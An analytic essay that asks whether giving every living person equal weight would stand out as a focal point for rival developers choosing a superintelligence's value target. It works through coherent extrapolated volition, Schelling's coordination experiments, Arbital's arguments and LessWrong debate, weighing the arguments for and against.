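# Why weighting every person equally stands out as a value target for superintelligence, and which of the reasons hold

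## Focal points and the question of whose values count

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. Whoever builds one has to choose its *value target*, meaning what it should bring about and whose wishes it should count. A lone developer could choose privately, but rival developers and the governments behind them each have reason to fear the target that another would pick, so they might all do better to agree on one beforehand. One candidate is equal per-person weighting, which gives each of the n living humans a 1/n share of influence on the result.

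Advocates of weighting every person equally often call it the obvious rule as well as a good one, meaning that rivals would converge on it because each expects the others to. They give four reasons. The rule is symmetric, since swapping any two people changes nothing. It is the only rule of its kind. It favours nobody, so nobody has to justify special treatment. It also follows precedents that most of the world knows, such as one person, one vote and universal human rights.

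### What a value target has to specify

Most of this discussion builds on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed as a task for a superintelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. To *extrapolate* a volition is to work out that better-informed choice. Yudkowsky then extends the idea far beyond this case, asking what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together.

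The word "coherent" refers to how the proposal handles disagreements that remain after extrapolation. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki page on the proposal, gives the example that nearly all humans, however much they learned, might object to being turned into paperclips but never agree on pizza toppings. The system should then stop people from being turned into paperclips and take no action on pizza toppings.

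Recent papers that discuss CEV tend to depart from it. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects that CEV assumes a single underlying set of values awaiting discovery, and holds instead that disagreement is deep and persistent. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, like the move from people's current preferences to idealised ones, but object that CEV cannot start until someone has solved the whole problem of extrapolation.

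Neither objection removes the question of whose wishes count. Any method that derives a target from people's wishes needs an *extrapolation base*, the set of beings whose wishes the system extrapolates and counts. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why even a very clever AI can't work out the right base for itself. Designers have to decide at the start who has standing, how to find out what those beings value, and how to combine the answers, because any procedure for revising the base must begin with some set of members. Baum compares this with women's suffrage, since women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

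Yudkowsky's design has the same feature. He describes CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that may rewrite itself, and he imagines a later round in which the majority extends citizenship to chimpanzees. But the programmers still have to choose who is in the first round, as Yudkowsky acknowledges: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

The other thing to specify is the *weight* of each member of the base, meaning that member's share of influence on the result. Weights are easy to overlook in CEV because Yudkowsky did not want a simple head count. A mild and muddled preference among 60% of humanity, he wrote, might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. But the result still depends on weights. Yudkowsky doesn't commit to a formula, but the simplest one is a weighted sum, which multiplies the strength of each person's preference by that person's weight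 and adds up the results. With equal weights, the 10% win once they care more than six times as much as the 60%. If the weight of everyone in the minority is halved, they have to care more than twelve times as much. Two developers could therefore agree on every detail of the extrapolation and still disagree strongly about the weights.

Arbital gives everyone equal weight, and calls extrapolating everybody "the obvious Schelling point". The phrase refers to a specific theory.

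### Meeting in New York

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. They knew only that the other person had the same instructions and that their guesses had to match. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When Schelling also asked what time they would go, almost everyone chose noon.

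Any spot in the city would suit the two people, Anna and Ben, equally well, provided they both go there. In game theory, meeting at any one spot is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which neither person could do better by changing only their own. There are thousands of these equilibria, and the payoffs give Anna and Ben no reason to prefer one. Anna wants to go where Ben will go. Ben will go where he expects Anna to go, which depends on where he thinks she expects him to go, and so on without end. More careful calculation doesn't help. The regress stops only if a place occurs to Anna and she expects that it will occur to Ben too, and that he will think the same about her. Grand Central can be that place even if it is neither pleasant nor central, as long as each of them expects the other to expect it.

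An option that people converge on in this way is called a *focal point*, or Schelling point, and its property of standing out to all of them is called *salience*. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), the standard tools of game theory have had trouble with salience because it can't be written directly into a game's payoffs. Two games with identical payoffs can have different focal points if their choices are labelled differently.

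Schelling tried other puzzles on what he called an unscientific sample, and the results show how much labels can help people coordinate. Asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Asked to tick the same one of sixteen squares in a grid, 24 out of 41 ticked the top left corner. Two random people from the second group would have matched at least a third of the time, compared with one time in sixteen if they had ticked squares at random. The samples are tiny, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

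Schelling suspected that his respondents to the New York question chose Grand Central partly because they were in New Haven, Connecticut. He wrote that prominence depends on time, place and who the people are. Ordinary people lost in a circular area may walk to its centre, but only someone with mathematical training would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Whether a value target is salient therefore depends on who the parties are and what they know, and a rule that seems natural to every philosopher might not occur to officials in a defence ministry.

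### When interests conflict and the parties can talk

Unlike Anna and Ben, who don't care where they meet, rival developers care very much whose values win. The New York case would therefore be of little use if focal points worked only among people with nothing to disagree about.

Schelling tested this by changing the payoffs in the heads-or-tails game. The players still had to match, but heads now paid player A $3 and player B $2, while tails paid A $2 and B $3. Although B would prefer tails, 15 of the 22 people in B's position chose heads, as did 16 of the 22 in A's. Most of the B's evidently saw that they would win nothing by holding out for tails against a partner who expected heads.

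Schelling judged that the players had done substantially better than chance, which seems a bit generous. On his figures, a randomly chosen A and B would match about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for people tossing coins and about 75% in the version without a conflict. Nearly all the benefit also went to the A's, since the average B would have earned about $1.25, the same as by tossing a coin.

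Alphabetical order, a stronger cue, held up much better. Three players, holding the letters A, B and C, each had to write the three letters in some order. If all the lists matched, the player whose letter came first got $3, the next $2 and the last $1; otherwise nobody got anything. Nine of 12 A's, 10 of 12 B's and 14 of 16 C's wrote ABC. The C's chose it most often, even though they had the most to gain from another order. At these rates, three such players would all have agreed more than half the time, compared with one time in 36 if they had chosen orders at random. So people can still coordinate when their interests conflict, but the conflict reduces coordination a good deal more when the focal point is weak than when it is strong.

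Schelling thought that negotiators have to guess at each other's expectations even when they can talk, as developers negotiating over a value target could. In most negotiations, there is a range of settlements that every party prefers to its *disagreement point*, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Anywhere in that range, at least one party would give up a little more rather than lose the deal, and the other side probably knows it. Since either side could have got a bit more by insisting, neither has a reason to stop at a settlement just because it is acceptable. Talks end at a point from which neither side expects the other to retreat, and each side's expectation depends on what it thinks the other expects.

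A negotiator who has demanded 60% and comes down to 50% can plausibly refuse to go lower, because they can at least ask "If not here, where?" and the other side may have no good answer. If they come down to 49%, they have passed the last obvious stopping point, and the other side will wait for further concessions.

Schelling's evidence from real negotiations is anecdotal. The governments funding UNRRA, the relief agency set up during the Second World War, considered many formulas for sharing the cost and ended with a flat 1% of gross national product. A few years after the war, several oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East moved quickly to a 50-50 split. Talk can change which option is focal, and Schelling did not expect negotiators to end up exactly where people guessing silently would. He also noticed that much of the bargaining happens before the negotiators meet. A committee's starting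 point depends on whether it has to divide "dues" or "taxes", and on which national statistics its staff have prepared. By the same logic, a meeting on value targets might turn out differently if the briefing papers listed populations rather than computing capacity.

### What makes an option stand out

Schelling proposed that people's expectations converge on outcomes with "prominence, uniqueness, simplicity, precedent, or some rationale" that makes them different in kind from the alternatives around them. Uniqueness does more than draw attention to an outcome.

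In another of his puzzles, two parachutists land in different parts of an area and must find each other using identical maps. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, people headed for the crossroads. When it had many crossroads and one house, most headed for the house. In one trial, all eleven people who chose the house met there, while the four who chose a crossroads picked four different ones. If a map has three houses, two people who each decide to go to a house have only a one in three chance of meeting, however striking the houses are. A less striking landmark does better if there is only one of it, because agreeing on a kind of answer is enough only when there is one answer of that kind.

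The focal-point argument is probably the most interesting part of the case for equal weights. If the parties agreed that one person should count double, they would still have to choose that person, and there are as many versions of the rule as there are people. If they agreed that richer people should count for more, they would still have to decide how much more, whether to subtract debts, and on what date to measure wealth. If they agreed on the same weight for everyone, they would have nothing more to settle about the size of the weights, although they would still have to decide who "everyone" is and what exactly each person gets an equal amount of.

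The choice of focal point can also depend on how people reason. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) lists cognitive hierarchy theory and team reasoning among the later models of salience. In a cognitive hierarchy, people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Those at the bottom may pick whatever comes to mind first, and those above them try to predict that pick and match it. In team reasoning, each person follows the rule they think would serve the group best if everybody followed it. With three striking houses and one dull crossroads, the two can give different answers, since the first thing to come to mind may well be a house. A developer deciding whose values to count would plausibly think first of its own or its country's, so rivals who acted on their first thoughts would choose different values. Equal weighting looks much more natural as an answer to which rule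 would serve the group best, so its salience may depend on the parties already seeing themselves as having a joint problem.

The four reasons for weighting each person equally match Schelling's list fairly well, with symmetry covering two of his five items. Each match depends on a condition that might not hold.

| Property on Schelling's list | Reason offered for equal weighting | Condition for the reason to work |
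|---|---|---|
| Prominence | It is symmetric between people | The parties think of the problem in terms of persons, and not states, companies or contributions |
| Simplicity | It is symmetric, so 1/n is the only number anyone needs | The parties find no other rule about as simple |
| Uniqueness | It is the only rule of its kind | No rival rule is also the only one of its own kind |
| Some rationale | It favours nobody who would have to defend the favour | All parties think that unequal weights need a defence and equal ones do not |
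| Precedent | It follows one person, one vote and universal human rights | These precedents come to mind before those that point elsewhere |

These conditions should not be taken for granted, since in Schelling's own tax problem a mention of unequal incomes drew people away from an equal split. But Schelling set a fairly low bar for a rationale. A weak argument is enough if it gives a party a reason to stop at this point that would not apply equally to a neighboring one.

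### Standing out, being fair and lasting

Discussions of value targets often conflate whether an option stands out, whether it is fair, and whether the parties would keep to it, even though an option can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Myerson's (2009) *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* describes a small game in which an outcome can stand out without being fair. Two players can each claim an asset or defer. Say the asset is worth 99, and if both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. If both know of a custom that the asset belongs to player 1, player 2 does best to defer and get nothing, because claiming would mean a fight and a loss of 1. If the custom names player 2 instead, the roles reverse. Either custom makes one outcome stand out, and that outcome lasts because neither player gains by departing from it alone, but nothing in the game makes it fair. Schelling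 said much the same about his own results. Splitting the difference over a kidnapper's ransom is a neat 50-50 division, but few people would call it just.

Fairness can still help make an outcome salient. If both players share an idea of justice and know that they share it, they may both expect the outcome it favours. Myerson stresses that this works even for people who care only about their own gain. Schelling suspected that some of the apparent moral force of a fair solution is really its power to focus attention. A standard of fairness that only one side recognises cannot coordinate expectations in this way, even if it is sound.

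Whether the parties would keep to an option is a separate question. Myerson notes that a leader can direct everyone's attention to a plan and still see it collapse if the plan is not an equilibrium, meaning that someone can gain by deviating. This problem doesn't arise in the New York example, because once Anna expects Ben at Grand Central, she has no reason to go anywhere else. But a developer might have a reason to break an agreement on a value target. Equal weighting could work as a focal point in the negotiation, with every developer seeing it as the obvious choice and signing up to it, and one of them could still secretly train its system to favour its own people.

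The discussion below addresses the first question, whether equal per-person weighting stands out to all the parties. Fairness affects the answer when the parties share a view of what is fair and know that they share it. Even a rule that stands out to everyone needs verification and enforcement to make signatories keep their word.

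## The case that equal weight is the obvious choice

Most defenders of equal weighting started from the builder's position. They imagined choosing a superintelligence's goal and asked which goal they could defend to everyone who had no part in the choice. The bargaining argument, in which rivals look for a rule that each can expect the others to accept, draws heavily on those earlier arguments.

### Why the programmers get no extra votes

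When Yudkowsky described CEV in 2004, he pictured a small team, perhaps his own, building the first superintelligence. He didn't want that team to hijack humanity's future. He called AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" and held that their job didn't entitle them to a larger vote than anyone else's.

Yudkowsky would let the programmers try another design for extrapolating people's wishes if the first went wrong, but he considered it gerrymandering to keep trying designs until one suited them personally. He allowed about three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. (Choosing among sixteen designs would give 4 bits.) He also refused to write in a bill of rights, although he guessed that humanity would end up wanting one, because he thought fixing part of the outcome in advance would amount to taking over the world.

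One objection is that people disagree about what is fair, so a rule that counts everybody equally may be no more neutral than any other. Yudkowsky's example is Dennis, who thinks fairness requires that he own the whole world. Programmers who count everybody equally have overruled Dennis. Yudkowsky replies by asking the objector what he should do instead, but he will delete the objector's own name from the advice before reading it. "Give the world to me" would then no longer specify who gets the world. "Give the world to anyone who claims it" would be unchanged, but following it would give everything to Dennis. Yudkowsky argues that even an utterly selfish adviser does best to recommend ignoring people like Dennis.

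The test deals with Dennis well enough. Yudkowsky remarked that he had never heard anyone make such a demand for themselves, only on behalf of an imaginary Dennis. But the test only removes names. A billionaire could still advise weighting people by wealth, or an engineer by technical skill, without naming anybody, so another method is needed to rule out advice that favours a group.

### Advice for an enemy

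People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote the first superintelligence. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that its programmers were skilled enough to control the system and cautious enough to fear ruining the future of Islam through a mistake they couldn't see. One of them suggests that they imagine an atheistic American Jew building a superintelligence, work out what advice would stop even him from doing terrible damage, and then follow that advice themselves. A colleague proposes telling him to study the Qur'an and implement it. He would never do that, so they need advice he might accept, and the best way to persuade him is to point out that he would want them to follow the same advice.

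Yudkowsky then applies the exercise to himself. He thinks the terrorists would tell him not to trust his present opinions, to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. They would rather he included only Muslims, but would know he wouldn't listen. He would give them the same advice and sternly warn them not to check whether the result was Islamic.

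This is much closer to a focal point than deleting names, since each side chooses its advice by working out what the other would accept. But the terrorists accept it because they expect that people who knew more would turn to Islam. They would lose a head count of present opinions, since only about a quarter of the world is Muslim. Yudkowsky doesn't expect people to turn to Islam, and hints that everyone might end up an atheist. At least one side is wrong about the result, and they can agree partly because neither has seen it yet.

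The example also leaves out the possibility that two enemies who advise only each other could agree to count the members of both teams and nobody else. Each team would then have half the influence, far more than a few dozen people would have among eight billion. Yudkowsky can rule this out by saying that programmers deserve no extra votes, but that is a moral premise he brings to the exercise, and rivals who don't share it might well agree to split the influence between themselves.

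He wanted to give people alive today no motive to fight over the starting conditions. A procedure that doesn't mention Democrats or Republicans, or specify whether France or Germany gets Alsace-Lorraine, gives them little to fight over. He joked that if the system needed arbitrary starting numbers, he would roll thirteen dice and then auction the dice on eBay. But even after setting aside every project run by a Dennis and every project too reckless to doubt itself, he wrote that he didn't know whether the remaining ones would have anything to fight over.

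Arbital gives one reason to think people would have less to fight over than it seems. Because the strength of people's wishes counts, animal-rights activists, for example, would not need to seize control of the system to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small minority that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. This helps only where the majority doesn't care much, so two religions that each want the whole world to convert would still have plenty to fight over.

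Nate Soares, who then ran the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, went further in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He argued that if researchers do the job properly, it shouldn't matter who does it. He guessed that extrapolating him alone would give nearly the same result as extrapolating all of humanity, because his extrapolated self would probably choose to extrapolate everyone. If that were true of everybody, people would have nothing to fight about and little reason to insist on equal weights, since any weights would give much the same result. A commenter disagreed with Soares, saying that people's values don't all converge and that every procedure for extrapolating them favours some values over others.

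Soares also reported that he left CEV out of his essay because, in his experience, a decent number of people see such plans as the agenda of one more political faction. This practical problem matters more for salience, since a rule can hardly serve as a focal point among people who consider it partisan.

### What Alice can say to Carol

Arbital's version of the argument is about persuasion. It starts with two physicists, Millikan and Nannikan, whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither wants the other's figure programmed into an AI, and neither would be happy with a figure in between. They could still agree to program in a method for weighing evidence and let the AI find the mass. According to the page, agreeing is easier before the AI has produced an answer.

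People who disagree about values could try the same thing, except that there may be no single right answer for the method to find. Alice and Bob might each expect that their wishes would still differ after any amount of learning. Alice would then prefer the AI to extrapolate her and not Bob. The argument that she will settle for everyone goes roughly like this:

1. Alice can't simply impose her choice. She has to win over Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. (This is a different Dennis, who will be working on the AI with Evelyn.)
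2. She could tell them that morality and justice favour her extrapolated wishes over Bob's. But nobody has computed either set of wishes, so she has nothing to point to, and Bob can make the same speech about his.
3. What would move Carol is a reason to think that Alice's extrapolated wishes are closer to Carol's own than Bob's are. Dennis and Evelyn will judge Alice in the same way.
4. If all of them are judging proposals by how close they come to their own extrapolated wishes, they may as well extrapolate everyone's.

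The flaw is in step 4, which leaves out the possibility of a faction. Suppose any three of the five can outvote the other two. Alice, Carol and Dennis could then extrapolate only themselves, and each would have a third of the influence instead of a fifth. Bob and Evelyn, left with nothing, could offer Dennis 40% to change sides and keep 30% each for themselves, and all three would gain. Alice and Carol could then make a better offer to one of those three, and so on. If people care only about the size of their share, a better offer can always undo a division among three. A faction whose members share a religion would be harder to break up.

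The equal five-way split isn't safe either, since any three of the five people could abandon it. But it stands out, like the lone crossroads in Schelling's parachute puzzle, because there are ten possible factions of three and only one group that contains everybody. So if the argument works, it works because the five need somewhere to stop, since Alice's lack of a good speech isn't enough by itself.

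The argument also supports including everyone more directly than it supports weighting them equally. In another example on Arbital, seven people get equal weight even though one of them funds the project and another builds it (a separate check lets the contributors reject the result). To get from inclusion to equality, we have to apply the argument again to weights. If Alice asks for a double share, Carol will wonder why the others shouldn't double hers instead. This works less well against the funder, who can offer money, than between Alice and Carol, who have nothing special to offer each other.

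Arbital's page presents early agreement as one of the main purposes of CEV. Alice, Bob and Carol could agree now on what Dennis and Evelyn should do with an AI that doesn't exist yet, and set up checks to make sure they do it. Once anyone can predict whose values a given set of weights will favour, those people will have a reason to insist on it.

### Who has to agree

The most explicit focal-point defence is in the comments on *Moral Alignment* (2025), a LessWrong post that proposed aligning AI to be good for all sentient beings. One commenter complained that CEV lets only humans be a source of values, which didn't seem quite just. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that people who say this are confusing morality with game theory. "It's a question of power, and associated need to coordinate, not caring," he wrote. In his view, everybody would ideally like a superintelligence to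 serve their values alone, but they share control because they need other people's cooperation, and at present humans decide what future AI systems will care about. Animals can't bargain, but humans who care about them can spend some of their influence on helping them.

This helps the focal-point argument because the parties don't have to agree on who matters morally. A government that cares little about foreigners can still see that foreigners could cause trouble. But the need to coordinate doesn't lead to equal weights by itself. As another commenter pointed out, weights based on the need for cooperation would be very unequal, because a head of state can cause far more trouble than a subsistence farmer. To get equal weights, Habryka also needs the second half of his case, which is about simplicity.

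He thinks any reasonable allocation is so much better than a "slap fight over world domination" that he wouldn't want to quibble over the details, but he worries that other people would. A more complicated proposal gives the parties more to dispute, which makes them more likely to race to build the system first instead of agreeing on one version. He thinks one vote for each living human is the option that stands out most. He would back a better focal point if somebody proposed one, so on this argument equality is mainly a way to avoid the fight.

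Habryka's auditing argument gives even hard-headed negotiators a reason to want simplicity. Whatever the parties agree on has to end up in the AI's instructions, and anyone who suspects cheating will want to inspect them. He sees those instructions as a natural bottleneck for auditing, and thinks this pushes strongly towards simple principles. If the negotiators agreed on a separate weight for the citizens of each of about 190 countries, every government would have to check about 190 numbers, and a small change to one of them could affect the whole future. With equal weights, each government would have to check only that the weights are all the same and that nobody has tampered with the list of people.

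This is probably the best argument in the *Moral Alignment* thread, but it applies only to the weights, which are a small part of the instructions. According to Arbital, even a phrase like "know more" is so complicated that developers might have to build a system that can learn what people mean before they could specify CEV. Auditors could easily check the weights, but the extrapolation would be as hard to check as ever. Simplicity also doesn't single out equal weights, since "Do what the president of the United States wants" is a very short instruction too.

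Habryka responds to rules of that kind with a prediction. He finds it implausible that a highly unequal plan could succeed without people panicking, racing, and "ultimately sacrificing the future", and in most such worlds he expects no good agreement at all. Equal weighting could therefore be unlikely and still be the best bet, if the unequal deals that look more realistic tend to end in disaster. Much of his case depends on this guess about politics.

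He adds that AI systems might do some of the bargaining, and that in good outcomes they would favour very strong focal points. He thinks Anthropic's model Claude would choose something similarly cosmopolitan, but he doesn't treat its current personality as much evidence of what later training will produce.

Habryka's last argument is from political practice. He writes that direct democracies exist and that "one person one vote" is surprisingly close to how humanity governs itself, so extending it to a superintelligence would be a relatively small step. He also calls the equality of all people something like a central constitutional principle of the United States, though he allows that the match is imperfect. When somebody objected that nobody holds a referendum on firing nuclear weapons, he answered that a launch decision has to be fast and a choice of values does not. That seems right about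 timing, but it leaves open whether countries bargaining with each other would think of a rule for counting votes inside a country.

### A demand that outsiders can share

Another commenter on *Moral Alignment* gave a reason that holds even if powerful parties don't find equality obvious. On this view, powerful people will certainly try to tilt the decision in their own favour. Many people would rather stop them, but each group wants its own amendment. Vegans want to add animals, Mormons want to give God's preferences infinite weight, and others want to include trees, future people or their dead ancestors. If each group holds out for its amendment, no coalition forms and the powerful win by default. The groups have some chance if they all drop their amendments and demand that everyone count equally.

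In this version, the people who have to converge are the billions outside the negotiations, and their position is a little more like that of Anna and Ben in New York. A developer who accepts a 1/n share gives up a chance to control the future. Most people would realistically get nothing otherwise, so they have much less reason to hold out for a different rule and can converge on a focal point more easily than the developers can.

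But the outsiders would need leverage before the decision was made. One participant in the thread guessed that neither of them would hear about such negotiations until they were over. The reply was that AI companies are already aligning and deploying models, probably by much the same process that they will use for the decisive one, and that the public is hearing about it. The public could still hear about a decision and be unable to block it, so even if equal weighting is an excellent slogan, the movement behind it might have no means of enforcing it.

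### Four claims that can fail separately

These arguments run together the four reasons for thinking that equal weighting stands out, and each reason needs something different to be true.

1. Equal weighting is symmetric, which is what Yudkowsky tries to get by deleting names. For symmetry to bring rivals together, they have to think in terms of individual people and also reject descriptions such as "the richest" or "whoever builds it", which favour particular people without naming them.

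2. Equal weighting is the only rule of its kind. The five-person argument and Habryka's worry about detail both rely on this. It fails if the parties also have in mind another rule that settles just as much, such as one share per country, or if "everyone equally" turns out to need as many extra decisions as its rivals do.

3. Anyone who asks for more than an equal share owes the others a reason, while nobody has to defend an equal one. Yudkowsky's refusal to give programmers extra votes is the clearest case. Even if the powerful parties accept that they owe a reason, the others would have to reject the ones they are likely to give, such as having paid for the system or built it.

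4. People already know equal weighting from elections and human rights. Besides coming to mind first when states and companies bargain with one another, those would have to be precedents for equal influence over an outcome, which is more than a right to vote or a guarantee of basic protections.

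## The case that equal weight does not stand out

Doubts that equal weighting is the obvious rule appear alongside the arguments for it. One critic, commenting on Arbital's CEV page, thinks too many rules are equally natural for any to stand out. Another, in the 2025 thread under *Moral Alignment*, expects a few powerful parties to strike whatever bargain their power allows, no matter how natural another rule might look. Defenders need to answer both objections, because even if equal weighting had no natural rivals, it would be no use if the strongest parties would never accept it.

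### Five people with five rules

Arbital's page says that Alice has no good moral case to make to the others for extrapolating her and not Bob. The critic replied that people in her position might lack a moral argument but could surely find an argument of some kind. The comment gives Arbital's characters new opinions:

- Alice wants equal weight for every living person.
- Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes a system could plausibly extrapolate.
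- Carol, who is rich, wants weights that follow people's current influence in the world.
- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for every human who has ever lived.
- Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for the people who would have existed in future generations.

The critic called these a tiny fraction of the plausible alternatives and doubted that any was a strong Schelling point. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique, calls the set of minds that the proposal includes totally arbitrary, which would make the output arbitrary too.

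An arbitrary option can still be focal, as Grand Central was, if nothing else is as prominent. The five-claimant objection is therefore serious only if the rival rules are about as prominent as Alice's. In that case, people who each tried to pick the obvious rule would pick different ones.

Most of the rival rules look weaker when someone tries to apply them. Carol has to say whether influence means money, votes, soldiers or computing capacity. Bob needs a cutoff, which might fall between apes and fish or between fish and insects. Which future people Evelyn would count depends on what the superintelligence does, so nobody can list them before making the decision the list was supposed to guide. Dennis's group is more definite, but most of its members left no trace of what they wanted. Alice's rule also leaves some questions open, though a good census would settle far more of it than of any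 other rule.

Only Carol clearly rejects equality. Alice, Bob and Dennis all want equal weights but disagree about whom to count, and Evelyn hasn't said how large her weights should be. So the comment is a better objection to "living people" than to "equally". Defenders of equal weight still have a problem, because the choice of group can matter enormously. By the usual estimates more than 100 billion humans have lived, so under Dennis's rule everyone now alive would together have less than a tenth of the influence.

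Self-interest might rule out some of these rivals. Every negotiator will be alive, and adding the dead or the unborn would dilute the negotiators' own shares, so all of them have a reason to prefer Alice's group. But they have the same reason to prefer an even smaller group, and the smallest one that suits them all contains only the negotiators.

A reply to the critic pointed to two new sections of Arbital's page and predicted, probably correctly, that they wouldn't satisfy the critic. One section defends limiting the group to living people because this is a simple boundary that includes everyone in the current political process. Animals and the dead can't withdraw their support if the designers leave them out. But Carol can use this argument too, since she can withdraw much more support than most people.

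The page also includes small children and uncontacted tribes, who can't support or oppose anything. It gives other reasons for including them, such as that ignoring powerless living people would be unkind and that their relatives might take offence. Excluding the dead because they have no power, but including babies out of kindness, may be good ethics. But it is a less reliable way to coordinate rivals, because a party that cares only about power, or only about kindness, would include a different set of people.

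### Enough influence not to defect

The critic's other argument starts from the defenders' own goal of getting people to cooperate instead of fighting over AI. The natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to *defect*, meaning to abandon the agreement and pursue their own plans. Equal weighting does nearly the opposite, because it massively reduces the influence of many people whose cooperation the agreement needs, including almost every researcher, investor and regulator.

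Suppose developers A and B have 5,000 staff each and will race if they fail to agree. In a race, A has a 50% chance of winning complete control of the future, B has a 30% chance, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves nothing for anyone. If each developer cares only about its own staff's wishes and values influence in proportion to its share, A will refuse any share below 50% and B any share below 30%. Equal weighting would give each developer's staff less than one millionth of the influence, so both would refuse it.

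Even if the race were much more dangerous, A would still demand far more than its staff would get under equal weighting. If the chance of disaster were 99%, with the other 1% divided between A and B in the same proportions as before, A would accept no less than about 0.6%, which is ten thousand times what its staff would get under equal weighting.

This objection would hold even if everyone agreed that equal weighting was the most prominent rule. A focal point helps people choose only among settlements they all prefer to no deal, and by accepting equal weighting, A would give up a good chance of getting everything.

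On the other hand, the critic's formula doesn't determine a settlement by itself. A and B need 80% between them, which leaves 20% to divide. One way to divide it is to treat the two developers symmetrically. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* explains that when players are dividing money, any symmetric bargaining solution splits the surplus over the disagreement point 50-50. A and B would each gain 10 percentage points, so A would end up with 60%, B with 40%, and the rest of humanity with nothing.

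The minimum shares would also be very hard to establish. A might claim a 70% chance of winning, B might claim 50%, and neither could prove the other wrong. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* describes the same problem in AI regulation. It argues that "shut it all down" is a Schelling point, while a proposal to shut down only on evidence of deception and power-seeking has several free variables, which the people spreading it can adjust to benefit themselves. The critic's formula has at least one free variable for every party, while Alice's has none for the size of the weights.

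A formula that gives people something for not defecting gives more to those who could do more harm by defecting. Thomas Cederborg pointed out how bad this can get, and Yudkowsky added his observation to Arbital's page in 2023. Suppose that if talks fail, a lottery will make someone dictator, with an equal chance for everyone. But 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99% would all create heaven, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them, slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% could therefore demand every resource in the universe in return for not creating hell, and the others would do better to agree. Yudkowsky accepted this as a more than sufficient reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. It is also a problem for defenders of equality, because giving everyone the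 same chance lets a tiny minority end up with everything.

Arbital's other new section offers the system's builders some protection. It supposes that 90% of humanity might, even after extrapolation, be happy to own artificial people as slaves. The system would first extrapolate everyone equally, then extrapolate the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, and let them accept or reject the result. If they rejected it, the system would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given the power. If the contributors rejected that too, the system would shut down.

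Arbital's proposal does give contributors extra power, but only to refuse the result. They are supposed to judge whether it is too horrible to allow, without considering whether they could hope for a better one. This would reassure a developer who feared a terrible future, but it offers very little to A, which is tempted to defect because it thinks it could get something better.

### Whether there will be enough for everybody

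Defenders can challenge the assumption that half the influence is worth half as much as all of it. If A's staff mainly want long, comfortable lives for themselves and their families, one eight-billionth of what a superintelligence could provide might be plenty. If an equal share is worth 95% as much to them as complete control, they would much prefer it to a 50% chance of winning the race.

A comment on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* relies on this kind of abundance. It argues that the universe is big and people's "amoral" preferences tend to concern how their own lives go, so most conflicts could be resolved by letting people live different sorts of lives.

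The critic on Arbital had anticipated this reply and accepted it for people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about the wider world, and satisfying any of those preferences takes resources that others want for something else. A person who wants there to be as many happy beings as possible will always have a use for another galaxy. A government that wants its religion practised everywhere won't be content with a very pleasant country of its own. The leaders of AI companies and great powers, who would be the ones negotiating, seem more likely than most people to have ambitions like these, so abundance might not satisfy them even if it satisfied nearly everyone else.

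Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives ambitious people a different reason to share power. In its toy example, each person would like to keep paying for simulations of themselves while everyone else pays for something they all value. Forethought thinks such shared goods are most likely to be funded if power is broadly distributed and a government can tax people for the goods they vote for. This is a decent argument for spreading power, but it supports many fairly broad distributions as well as the equal one, so it doesn't show which of them stands out.

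### A bargain among the powerful

The sceptic in the *Moral Alignment* thread predicted that if humanity avoids a takeover by AI systems, a small number of powerful people, some of them representing nations or other large groups, will probably negotiate an ad hoc distribution of influence. The sceptic considered equal weighting so implausible that it seemed "pointless to even discuss it as a pragmatic solution," and knew of no bargaining problem that people had solved by weighing the preferences of everyone in the world equally. The sceptic added that even most democracies don't work that way internally.

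The historical point is hard to dispute and deserves a lot of weight. States and companies have bargained over many things, often with millions of lives at stake, and have had plenty of opportunities to adopt a per-person rule if it were the obvious one. A superintelligence would raise the stakes far beyond any of those cases, but it isn't clear why this would make strong parties more generous.

"Ad hoc" may be too strong. UNRRA's flat 1% and the 50-50 oil royalties were simple formulas, as Schelling would have predicted, but neither was based on the number of people. Two leading AI powers could agree in a single line of text to split the future 50-50. That deal would be as easy to audit as equal weighting, and unlike equal weighting, it wouldn't require either power to give up nearly everything. Habryka may well be right that auditing favours simple principles, but that could still lead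 to this deal.

The powerful could reach it without sharing any moral principle. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2024) argues that societies stay together through their ways of resolving conflicts, even though their members never come to share objectives.

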